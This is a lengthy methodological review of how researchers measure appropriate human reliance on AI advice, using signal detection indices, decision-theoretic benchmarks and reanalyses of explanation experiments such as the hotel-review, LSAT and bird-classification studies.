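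Some attempts to reduce over-reliance only make people more reluctant to accept advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), psychologists at Paderborn University had 131 people classify images alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI that got worse for part of the time. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. They used signal detection analysis to compare performance with right and wrong advice, taking account of how each person had done alone. The sceptical instruction made performance worse, plausibly because a general warning doesn't help people identify which advice is wrong. Participants' trust in the AI went up after its advice had deteriorated. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result with language models. Three interventions each reduced over-reliance in at least some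 configurations but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

### Ten datasets and a second opinion

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection theory to analyse more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, drawn from ten datasets on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, criminal rearrest and online reviews. It compared AI advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides if they disagree. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

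When people disagreed with AI advice, they adopted it in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages give a discernment index of 0.14, a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also reluctant to take any. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) likewise reports that people tend to underuse diagnostic aids, and that they use them less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

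The tie-breakers in the tree, who did not know what the AI had said, sided with it in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. That is an index of 0.18, hardly better than 0.14. In these datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in 13%. By the formula for *w* and *D*, about 2.8 points of the tree's 3.5-point advantage then come from agreeing with the AI more often, and the rest from discernment.

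Berger and colleagues say that people given advice fall short both because they don't tell good advice from bad well enough and because they rely on advice too little. The tree mainly corrects the under-reliance. Poor discernment is the much larger problem, since perfect discernment would have added about 16 points.

Whether people needed better judgement or just greater willingness to accept advice varied by dataset. In Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. In a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they would have needed much better judgement. The signal detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. Berger and colleagues also applied the model to 16 experimental conditions with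 explanations and found no clear overall change in either d' or c.

Four of the ten datasets did not record what people decided before seeing the AI's advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing people who saw advice with a control group on each case. When everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI, nobody could have switched to its answer, so the acceptance rate was 0/0, which they set to zero. Unanimous agreement is presumably more common when the AI is right, so this probably makes people seem worse at accepting right advice than they were.

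Discernment also depends on what the AI shows. Li and Steyvers (2025) consider an AI that gives its confidence in each answer in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measure how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. By their formula, a person who is right 70% of the time can reach about 83% accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has an AUC of 0.85. The same person reaches only about 80% with an AI that is right 80% of the time but has an AUC of 0.60.

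The formula assumes that people use the confidence scores as well as possible. People may fall short of that, but when an experiment asked 110 people which colour was most common among moving dots, they did perform better when the AI's confidence was more informative. An explanation could have the same effect if it looked noticeably worse when the AI was wrong.

### Did highlighted words improve judgement?

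The hotel-review experiment is a good test of these measures because its main result was a rise in RAIR. Schemmer and colleagues do not report a discernment index, but we can calculate one from their group averages.

| | Verdict alone | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment index | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Bias (c) | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Without highlighting, people could not tell right verdicts from wrong ones at all. With it, they may have been slightly better at this and slightly more willing to accept a verdict.

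RAIR rose significantly and RSR did not fall significantly, but this does not rule out that people merely became more willing to accept the AI's advice. That would have lowered RSR by about as much as it raised RAIR, and the confidence intervals are compatible with such a change. They include, for example, a three-point rise in RAIR and a three-point fall in RSR.

A better test is the change in the index itself, which is about seven points. If the errors in the two ratios are independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +19. The errors are probably negatively correlated, because people who accept advice readily tend to have a high RAIR and a low RSR. This would narrow the interval, but the correlation would have to be strong for the interval to exclude zero. The data therefore favour a small improvement in discernment but do not establish one.

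To claim that an explanation leaves RSR essentially unchanged, researchers should decide beforehand what loss would matter, say five points, and then show that the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. The interval in this experiment extends nearly eight points on either side of the estimate. Reducing that to five would take about 240 people in each group instead of 100.

### Few cases, missing ratios and harder leftovers

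A participant's RAIR and RSR are very noisy when each ratio is based on about four cases, as in the hotel-review experiment. Someone who accepts advice at random will get a discernment index above 0.3 or below −0.3 about a third of the time. This noise will usually make the scores' correlations with trust or expertise look weaker than they are.

If a participant's first answer is never wrong when the AI is right, their RAIR is 0/0 and therefore undefined. This would be rare if people were right half the time and saw eight right verdicts. But Haduong and Smith had only eight reviews for each type of pressure. If four of the verdicts were right and four wrong, about 12% of participants would lack at least one ratio. The problem is worse with experts. A doctor who is right 90% of the time alone has a 43% chance of making no mistakes in eight cases where the AI is right, and so of having no RAIR.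 Excluding participants without a RAIR removes many of the best ones.

Sensitivity has a related problem, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. Researchers often add half a case to the numerator of each rate and one to the denominator, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to recognising AI teammates. With few cases, the correction largely determines the result. Someone who accepts all four correct pieces of advice and none of four incorrect ones gets a d' of about 2.6, while a perfect record on 40 of each gives 4.5.

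Averaging can also distort the results. Suppose one person adopts right advice in their only eligible case and another does so in three out of nine. The average of their ratios is 0.67, but pooling their cases gives four out of ten, or 0.40. The average gives too much weight to a single decision, while the pooled ratio mostly reflects the person who made more mistakes.

Explanations can also change which cases count toward RAIR. Suppose people initially get ten easy cases and ten hard ones wrong, then accept the AI's correct advice on 80% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. Their RAIR is 0.60. If they learn from explanations earlier in the experiment to solve the easy cases unaided, only the hard ones remain and RAIR drops to 0.40. The drop makes the explanations look harmful even though they helped. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the explanations change people's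 initial answers after the groups have formed.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by analysing individual decisions instead of ratios. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) codes every decision as a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the participant overrode the AI when it was wrong. For two-step data, a suitable *mixed model* would include every disagreement and predict the chance of switching:

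z(chance of switching) = b₀ + b₁·right + b₂·explained + b₃·(right × explained) + person + case

"Right" is 1 when the advice is right and 0 otherwise, and "explained" is 1 when there is an explanation and 0 otherwise. The last two terms allow for some people switching more than others and some cases leading to more switching. b₁ is d' without an explanation, b₂ is the change in people's tendency to accept wrong advice, and b₃ is the change in d'. In the 100-case example, b₃ would be about 0.06 for the persuasive explanation and 0.84 for the checkable one.

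In such a model, participants with only one disagreement have little influence on the results, and those with none cause no problem. But the model includes only disagreements, so explanations can still change which cases are counted. To prevent this, researchers can collect all the first decisions before anyone sees an explanation, much as the Paderborn psychologists did with a separate first session. They can also pretest the cases and choose more of those where people and the AI tend to disagree.

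### Measures that keep the initial agreements

The discernment index, like RAIR and RSR, ignores cases where the person and the AI agree at first. Cabitza and colleagues include these cases, in what Raees and Papangelis call the "dominance" view. *Under what influence* (2026), by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, including Cabitza, develops this view into a larger set of measures.

*Dominance strength* is the share of recommendations after which people change their answer. *Dominance orientation* is the number of changes that improve the answer minus the number that make it worse, divided by the total number of changes.

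| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance strength | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

These figures are for the 100-case example, where all changes follow disagreements. But the measures would also count corrections of mistakes that the person and the AI shared, which RAIR and RSR miss. However, dominance orientation, like accuracy, depends on the mix of cases. Someone who follows advice at random scores 0.33 with the stronger AI and −0.33 with the weaker one, so a positive score alone does not show discernment.

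A third measure, the *influence index*, compares people's agreement with the AI before and after they see its advice, correcting for chance. Campagner and colleagues applied it to four medical studies. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in 72%. The agreement fraction suggests that both groups relied on the AI equally, but the influence index was 0.00 for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists, who changed their answers four times as often (24% against 6%). The orthopaedists' figures are rough because each saw only 12 X-rays, but the contrast is large.

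Campagner and colleagues also argue that Cabitza's odds ratios are statistically better than RAIR and RSR because they use the whole sample instead of only the disagreements. This is doubtful. The ratio for automation bias still depends almost entirely on how many right answers people gave up and how many they kept when the AI was wrong. If there are ten such cases, adding 90 where everyone agreed says very little more about how people respond to wrong advice. (The paper also states that this ratio equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by its own formula it equals 1 when RSR is 0.5.)

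Their most ambitious measure uses changes in confidence to identify appropriate reliance when the person and the AI initially agree. If both are right, reliance counts as appropriate when the person becomes more confident. If both are wrong and the person keeps the wrong answer, it counts as appropriate when they become less confident. The second rule has some merit because a wrong answer held with less confidence is easier to correct later.

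But someone who is right and already certain cannot become more confident, so their correct decision counts as a failure under this measure. The radiologists scored only 0.28, although they were right 79% of the time before seeing any advice. Campagner and colleagues then adjust the score for chance, assuming that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall when the AI has no influence. Their adjusted score of −0.59 implies an expected chance score of about 0.55. Because the assumption ignores confidence that stays the same, the negative score may mean only that many radiologists saw no reason to change their rating.

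## Measuring reliance against what the user could have known

RAIR, RSR and d' compare people's decisions with the correct answers, which people do not know when they decide. Someone can follow wrong advice and still have made the best choice given what they could have known.

Suppose an AI answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 55% correctly. If their errors are independent, the AI alone is right on 36% of all questions (0.80 × 0.45) and the person alone on 11% (0.20 × 0.55), so the AI is right in about 77% of their disagreements. When nothing about a question suggests which of them is mistaken, the person should accept the AI's answer, even though doing so counts as over-reliance in the roughly 23% of disagreements where the AI is wrong.

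Without any clue, the person could avoid some of this over-reliance only by overruling the AI at random. Doing so in half the disagreements would raise their RSR from 0 to 0.50 but lower their score from 80 correct answers out of 100 to an average of 67.5.

### Grading the outcome or the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual definition *outcome-graded reliance*, because whether someone relied appropriately depends on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which people rely appropriately if they accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

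One of Fok and Weld's objections to outcome grading is that it depends on hindsight. A patient who consults the best doctor in the world has not made a mistake just because the treatment fails. Outcome grading can also give opposite grades to the same decision. Suppose two loan applications are identical in every detail, so the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Outcome grading counts following the AI as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no lender could have told them apart. In their most extreme example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Few people would call that over-reliance, even if this is the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong.

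These objections are strongest for single decisions. Over many cases, luck tends to average out, and if two groups judge the same loan applications, a difference in their RAIR or RSR is still some evidence of how they responded to the advice. But Schemmer and colleagues recognise that scoring 1 on both measures is not a realistic target.

Outcome-graded reliance also does not determine how well people perform. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise exactly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise classify the picture themselves. Avery then scores 82% (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80) and Blake 55%, although their reliance is equally good.

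Strategy grading requires an expectation about whether the person or the AI will do better. People who base this only on past performance will always follow the same party, so they cannot outperform both. They can if they also look at the case itself, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The AI's recommendation can also help. If a cautious AI rarely raises a false alarm, people can accept its positive findings and examine only the negative ones. Fok and Weld think explanations rarely help further unless they let people verify the answer.

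Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on whose expectation is used. If it is the person's own, someone who wrongly believes that an AI is almost infallible counts as relying appropriately whenever they follow it. Fok and Weld accept that people with poor estimates of their own and the AI's accuracy may perform worse, but they do not say how to calculate the right expectation.

### A rational decision-maker as the standard

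In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's first answer and the AI's. They compare real participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker who faces the same choices and sees the same *signal*, meaning the case, both recommendations and any explanation. This decision-maker also knows how likely each recommendation is to be right given any signal.

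| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | γ | Share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer |
| Rational baseline | R∅ | Best expected score from always following the same party |
| Rational benchmark | R | Best expected score from choosing case by case |
| Restricted benchmark | Rᵐ | Best expected score at the participants' own reliance level |
| Behavioural performance | B | The participants' actual expected score |

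The reliance level is the same as the switch fraction. Let S_person and S_AI be the payoffs from following the person's first answer and the AI's, and let *v* be the signal. Then

R∅ = max(E[S_person], E[S_AI])

R = E[max(E[S_person | *v*], E[S_AI | *v*])].

The rational decision-maker compares the two averages and chooses once for the baseline, R∅, but uses the signal to choose again in each case for the benchmark, R. The difference, Δ = R − R∅, is how much she can gain by combining the person's judgement with the AI's.

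For the restricted benchmark, she has to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the participant did when the participant and the AI disagreed, but she can choose which cases. She ranks the disagreements by how much better she expects the AI to do than the participant, then accepts the AI's answer from the top of the list down until she has accepted as many as the participant did.

The restricted benchmark divides the participants' shortfall into two parts:

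reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

*Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Their sum is (R − B)/Δ, which is 0 for people who reach the benchmark and 1 for people who only reach the baseline. If the sum is above 1, people would have done better by always following whichever party is better on average.

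People now over-rely if their reliance level is higher than the rational decision-maker's and under-rely if it is lower, so a single decision can no longer count as either. Guo, Wu and colleagues measure the resulting loss in payoff because a wrong reliance level is sometimes harmless. For example, if neither the person nor the AI has any information about the answer, how often the person follows the AI makes no difference.

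In the example where the AI is 80% accurate, the person is 55% accurate and there are no clues, the benchmark and the baseline are both 80. The rational decision-maker always follows the AI, and so does a person who relies on it appropriately. Because Δ is 0, the two losses are undefined. Researchers have to report the shortfall in ordinary points instead.

This standard can assume more than the user could have known, because the rational decision-maker knows the odds and participants often don't. For instance, Schemmer and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was. Part of the measured loss may therefore reflect information participants were missing rather than a failure to use what they had.

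### The 100-case example again

In the invented example with 100 cases, the AI alone gets 80 right, which is the rational baseline. If the signal always shows who is right in a disagreement, the rational decision-maker misses only the ten cases where both are wrong. She gets 90 right, so Δ is 10. She accepts the AI's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.67.

| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
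|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted in disagreements (of 30) | 13 | 22 | 16 |
| Reliance level | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Actual score | 77 | 80 | 82 |
| Restricted benchmark | 83 | 88 | 86 |
| Reliance loss | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With advice alone, people accept the AI's answer 13 times, rightly in ten cases and wrongly in three. The rational decision-maker, if limited to accepting 13 answers, would accept 13 right ones and keep all ten of the person's own right answers, scoring 83. People therefore lose seven cases by accepting too few answers and another six by accepting some wrong ones.

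The persuasive explanation makes people over-rely slightly, accepting 22 answers instead of 20, but that excess is only two cases. The main problem is that they accept six wrong answers and reject four right ones. The checkable explanation leaves people too reluctant to accept advice, but it has the lowest total loss, 0.8, compared with 1.0 for the persuasive explanation and 1.3 for advice alone.

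Discrimination loss depends on how many answers people accept as well as how well they choose which to accept. It is higher with the persuasive explanation than with advice alone, although the discernment index is 0.20 in both, because choosing the right cases matters most when people accept about the right number of answers. Someone who accepts every answer makes no selection, so their discrimination loss is 0 and their entire shortfall counts as reliance loss. A low discrimination loss therefore shows good judgement only if people accept and reject enough answers for their choices to matter.

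### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. They plotted the losses without giving exact figures, so readers can see which were large but can only estimate their sizes.

Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment tested levels of assistance ranging from none to the classifier's verdict with a statement of its accuracy. Each level had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Showing the verdict raised participants' accuracy from 51% with no assistance to roughly 62%, a relative gain of about 21%. Adding the accuracy statement raised it to roughly 75%, a relative gain of about 46% over no assistance.

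These are large improvements, but the rational baseline was 87%, which participants could have reached by accepting every verdict. No group came close. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, because people's own judgements added hardly any information to the classifier's. Guo, Wu and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. (Participants did not make a first decision before seeing the verdict, so the unaided judgements in the calculation presumably came from other people.)

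Participants who were told the classifier's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the classifier was more likely to be right than they were. This is possible, since someone who knows that a classifier is right 87% of the time may overrule it only when they feel very sure. But the figure was the same for every review, so participants could not use it to tell which verdicts were wrong. Lai and Tan also found that people were not sensitive to the number itself, because they followed the classifier more often with an accuracy statement than without one, even when the statement indicated poor accuracy.

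In one task in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong.

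Guo, Wu and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, with or without explanations. But the restricted benchmark was very close to the unrestricted one, so this excess lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, meaning that they accepted the AI's answer at about the right rate but on the wrong questions.

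People here needed help identifying the questions on which the AI was likely to fail. Even a perfectly judged warning to be more sceptical would have recovered only the small reliance loss, because over-reliance was not the main problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that explanations should include information about when the AI's recommendations tend to be right, instead of only describing how it reached them. They add that discrimination loss may arise because people misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own. The framework does not separate these two causes, although their remedies differ.

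The third reanalysis was of *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), in which lay people saw a defendant's demographics, current charge and criminal history. They estimated the probability of re-arrest and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. Some saw the AI's assessment immediately, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessment. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

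In the reanalysis, people who decided first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Deciding first may therefore help people follow advice about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it. This finding needs caution because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different method describes the improvement as occurring among people who saw the assessment immediately.

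Guo, Wu and colleagues also conclude that people were better at estimating probabilities than at making yes-or-no predictions. Much of that difference may come from the scoring. A prediction *a* earns 1 − (*a* − θ)², where θ is 1 if the defendant is re-arrested and 0 if not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75, whereas someone who tosses a coin for each yes-or-no prediction scores 0.50 on average. A better comparison is with people's unaided scores on the same task. People scored higher with the AI's assessment than without it when they estimated probabilities, but about the same when they answered yes or no.

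### What an explanation could be worth

The 2024 framework measures how well people use advice but does not isolate the explanation's contribution. To measure that contribution, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose three quantities in *Explanations are a Means to an End*: the most an explanation could be worth on a task, what it could add to human judgement, and what it does add in an experiment.

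| Quantity | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R_X − R∅ | The best possible decisions with the case information X, and the best without seeing the case |
| Human-complementary value | R_X − R_H | The best possible decisions with X, and the best someone could make knowing only what people decided without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | B_with − B_without | People's actual scores with and without the explanation |

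R∅ means something different here. It is the best score from taking the same action in every case, such as calling every hotel review fake, rather than the score from always following the person or the AI. R_H is the best score the rational decision-maker could get using only the decisions people made without the explanation.

The theoretic value depends on how much the case information can improve decisions, not on the explanation, and researchers can calculate it before running an experiment. If the value is close to zero, no explanation can help much, and they should choose another task.

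The reason is a mathematical result about perfectly rational agents. An explanation such as highlighting is a function of the case and the AI's verdict, so a rational decision-maker could have worked it out from them, and adding it leaves R unchanged. She gains nothing even from the verdict if she sees everything the AI saw. An explanation of this kind can help only people who do not make full use of the information in front of them. Highlighting in a hotel review, for example, may draw attention to words whose significance the reader would have missed.

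Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish what someone could learn from the explanation alone (R_Z − R∅, where Z is the explanation) from what they could learn only by going back to the case (R_X − R_Z, where X is the case). In a chest X-ray example, explanations that showed similar patients contained more information about the disease than highlighting did, but all the explanations contained much less than the full case, so a doctor would have had to combine any of them with the X-ray.

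They also applied the method to Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. Without an explanation, participants' decisions were worth about 0.1 more than the baseline, roughly a fifth of the theoretic value, so explanations had a lot of room to help. The table shows the behavioural value of each type of explanation, which is the increase in accuracy over people who saw the verdict without an explanation.

| Explanation | Increase in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
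|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

All three explanations helped, but the random highlighting gave most of the benefit of the real highlighting, presumably because it also made people follow an accurate classifier more often. A positive behavioural value therefore does not show that people learned anything from an explanation.

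In another of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people decided whether product reviews were positive or negative, and the effects of explanations ranged from −0.02 to +0.01. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that their method, applied before the experiment, would have predicted this failure. That is encouraging, but they already knew the result, so publishing predictions for several tasks in advance would be a better test.

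### Unique cases, uncertain payoffs and effort

The benchmarks are only as accurate as the estimate of what the rational decision-maker could know. If every hotel review in an experiment is unique, a naive calculation treats each review's full text as a signal that occurs once and has one known answer, so the rational decision-maker appears to know every answer with certainty. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, because the calculation fits the particular reviews in the data instead of patterns that would apply to new ones.

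Suppose that people in the 100-case example cannot tell who is right in a disagreement, but can tell whether the case is of an unusual type. The AI is right in 16 of the 18 ordinary disagreements but only four of the 12 unusual ones. A rational decision-maker therefore accepts the AI's answer in the ordinary disagreements and keeps her own in the unusual ones. She gets 84 cases right (60 + 16 + 8), compared with the 90 she would get if she always knew who was right.

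| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Checkable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss, perfect information | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination loss, perfect information | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Reliance loss, one clue | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Discrimination loss, one clue | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Measured against a benchmark that uses perfect information, people who see the checkable explanation seem to have two equally serious problems, accepting too little advice and choosing the wrong cases in which to accept it. Measured against a benchmark that uses only one clue, they choose cases almost as well as anyone could, and most of their loss comes from accepting too little advice. An overfitted benchmark can therefore count it as an error when people miss differences that nobody could have noticed.

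Guo, Wu and colleagues address this by calculating an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is the naive benchmark. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and tell the rational decision-maker only which group a case belongs to. They choose the number of groups by checking that the results also hold for data they set aside. Their main results use the upper limit, but they report reaching the same conclusions with grouped cases, including that discrimination loss was the main problem in the law school task. This makes it less likely that overfitting produced that result.

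Grouping only partly solves the problem. In the hotel-review analysis, half the reviews were fake, so the baseline was 0.5. If 0.1 is a fifth of the theoretic value, the benchmark must be close to 100%, far above the classifier's 87%. These figures are rounded and the true benchmark could be considerably lower, but they suggest it may still be too high. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also acknowledge that participants who see full cases may have more information than a rational decision-maker who knows only the group. They recommend also showing participants the grouped information, but it is hard to see how this would work for hotel reviews.

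People may also know things that are not in the data. For example, a doctor who has examined a patient may have noticed something that appears in neither the X-ray nor the medical record. The proposed remedy is to add the doctor's decisions to the information that the rational decision-maker receives. If this improves the rational decision-maker's score, the doctor evidently knows something that is missing from the data, and researchers should use the higher score as the benchmark. This works only to the extent that the doctor's decisions reflect that knowledge.

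Researchers must also specify how good or bad each outcome of a decision is. Most experiments count correct answers, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose an AI estimates a 90% probability that a patient is healthy, and a doctor considers missing a disease 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor should order the biopsy, because the expected harm is 0.10 × 20 = 2 without it and 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 with it. An analysis based on accuracy would count the doctor's decision as under-reliance on the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues recognise that apparent losses can arise because participants' goals differed from those the researchers assumed.

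In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while omitting the biopsy scores 0.5 in either case. The theoretic value is then about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Few doctors would score sparing a healthy patient a biopsy the same as missing a disease. The numbers are only for demonstration, but they show how strongly a benchmark depends on somebody's judgement of what matters.

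Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose comparing explanations over a range of payoffs when the exact payoffs are uncertain. With two possible actions, each set of payoffs corresponds to a threshold, such as ordering a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. If one explanation is at least as informative as another at every threshold, it is at least as useful whatever the payoffs are. If the ranking changes between thresholds, someone still has to decide which thresholds matter. They also suggest using the lowest theoretic value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 as a guaranteed minimum. As defined, that minimum is always zero, because at a threshold of 0 the best action is the same whatever the evidence, so the calculation is useful only over a narrower range of plausible thresholds.

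Time and effort are harder to include in the benchmarks, which use the payoff from the final decision and assume the rational decision-maker has unlimited attention at no effort. Lai and Tan paid participants five cents per review and a 40% bonus, or two cents, for each correct answer. If reading an explanation for 30 seconds raised someone's chance of being right from 75% to 85%, it would earn them an extra 0.2 cents on average, or 24 cents an hour. Skipping the explanation would be reasonable, but the framework would count the resulting mistakes as losses.

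Guo, Ustun and Hullman partly answer this objection by describing how explanations might help people for whom thinking takes effort. Some people perceive a case imprecisely, and an explanation can make the important details easier to extract. Others have accurate beliefs but do not always choose the best action, and an explanation can help them judge whether to adopt the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation can be useful without containing new information, but the scores do not include the effort of thinking.

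Fok and Weld focus on how much effort it takes to check an answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Following a highlighted path is much easier than solving the maze, so people can easily catch the AI's mistakes. They argue that even highlighting 90% of the path might be enough. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, one highlighted path hardly helps, because people would still have to find the routes to the other two.

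Researchers could include effort by putting a price on people's time and subtracting it from the score. In the 100-case example, people with the checkable explanation get 82 decisions right, compared with 80 for someone who accepts every answer. The explanation is worthwhile only if those two extra correct decisions are worth more than the time it takes to judge 100 cases and check the AI's explanations. They very likely are for cancer diagnoses, but they are not for hotel reviews at two cents each.

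## What explanations of predictive models did to reliance

In experiments with classifiers and other predictive models, some people used explanations to check the model's advice, and others took them as a sign that the model was competent. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when blindly following the AI is not the best strategy, so they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each group had about 100 people, and those who judged reviews had to be more accurate than the AI to earn an accuracy bonus.

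The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. Some groups saw an explanation for only the AI's top answer, and others also saw one for its second-ranked answer. An "adaptive" version added the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

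On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting for that answer. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the comparison group in any of the three tasks. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right, but the losses when it was wrong largely cancelled out those gains.

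The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw highlighting did about 5% better than the comparison group. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and soon became wary because they learned the right answer after each review. In comments afterwards, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered LSAT questions.

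The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but did not make them significantly more accurate. Low confidence was only a weak sign that the AI was wrong. In each set, the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so rejecting its answer on all 25 would have avoided seven mistakes but introduced 18.

Few participants reported using the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of the roughly 330 people who had seen explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, 138 mentioned using them, including 17 who used them to check the reasoning and 29 who used them to skim the text faster. On the beer reviews, more participants found the adaptive explanations useful when a researcher had picked the phrases to highlight (53%) than when software had picked them (38%), but accuracy did not differ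 significantly.

This was a harder test than most because the comparison group could already see the AI's confidence. Some participants even followed a rule based on it, such as accepting any answer with confidence above 85%. An explanation that added no benefit here might still have helped people who saw only the AI's answer.

Casolin and colleagues made that comparison using the two-step protocol. They asked 274 people to name the species of bird in 12 photographs, with reference pictures to help them. The AI was right on seven. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, and the other three also saw an explanation. The second group saw the photograph with the most influential pixels highlighted, the third saw the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data, and the fourth saw those similar photographs with highlighting.

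| | RAIR | RSR | Discernment index | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 41.1% | 88.8% | 0.30 | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 79.3% | 0.28 | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 0.23 | 63.4% |

The two groups that saw similar photographs had a significantly higher RAIR than the group that saw highlighting alone. Compared with the group that received only advice, their RAIR was not significantly higher, but their RSR was significantly lower (the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1 to 25 percentage points). The discernment index, calculated here from the group averages, was no higher with any explanation than without one. Seeing similar photographs seems to have made people more willing to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong.

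These ratios are imprecise because a typical participant had only about three cases for each ratio. When a participant had no eligible cases, Casolin and colleagues set the ratio to 50%, which pulls the averages towards 50%. They describe their analysis as exploratory.

A second part of the experiment suggests why the similar photographs misled people. Participants had to guess the AI's suggestion for new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had named, people guessed its suggestion correctly about 34 percentage points more often than with highlighting. The similar photographs helped people work out which species the AI had named, but if the bird in the picture really does resemble that species, seeing the resemblance makes the mistake more believable.

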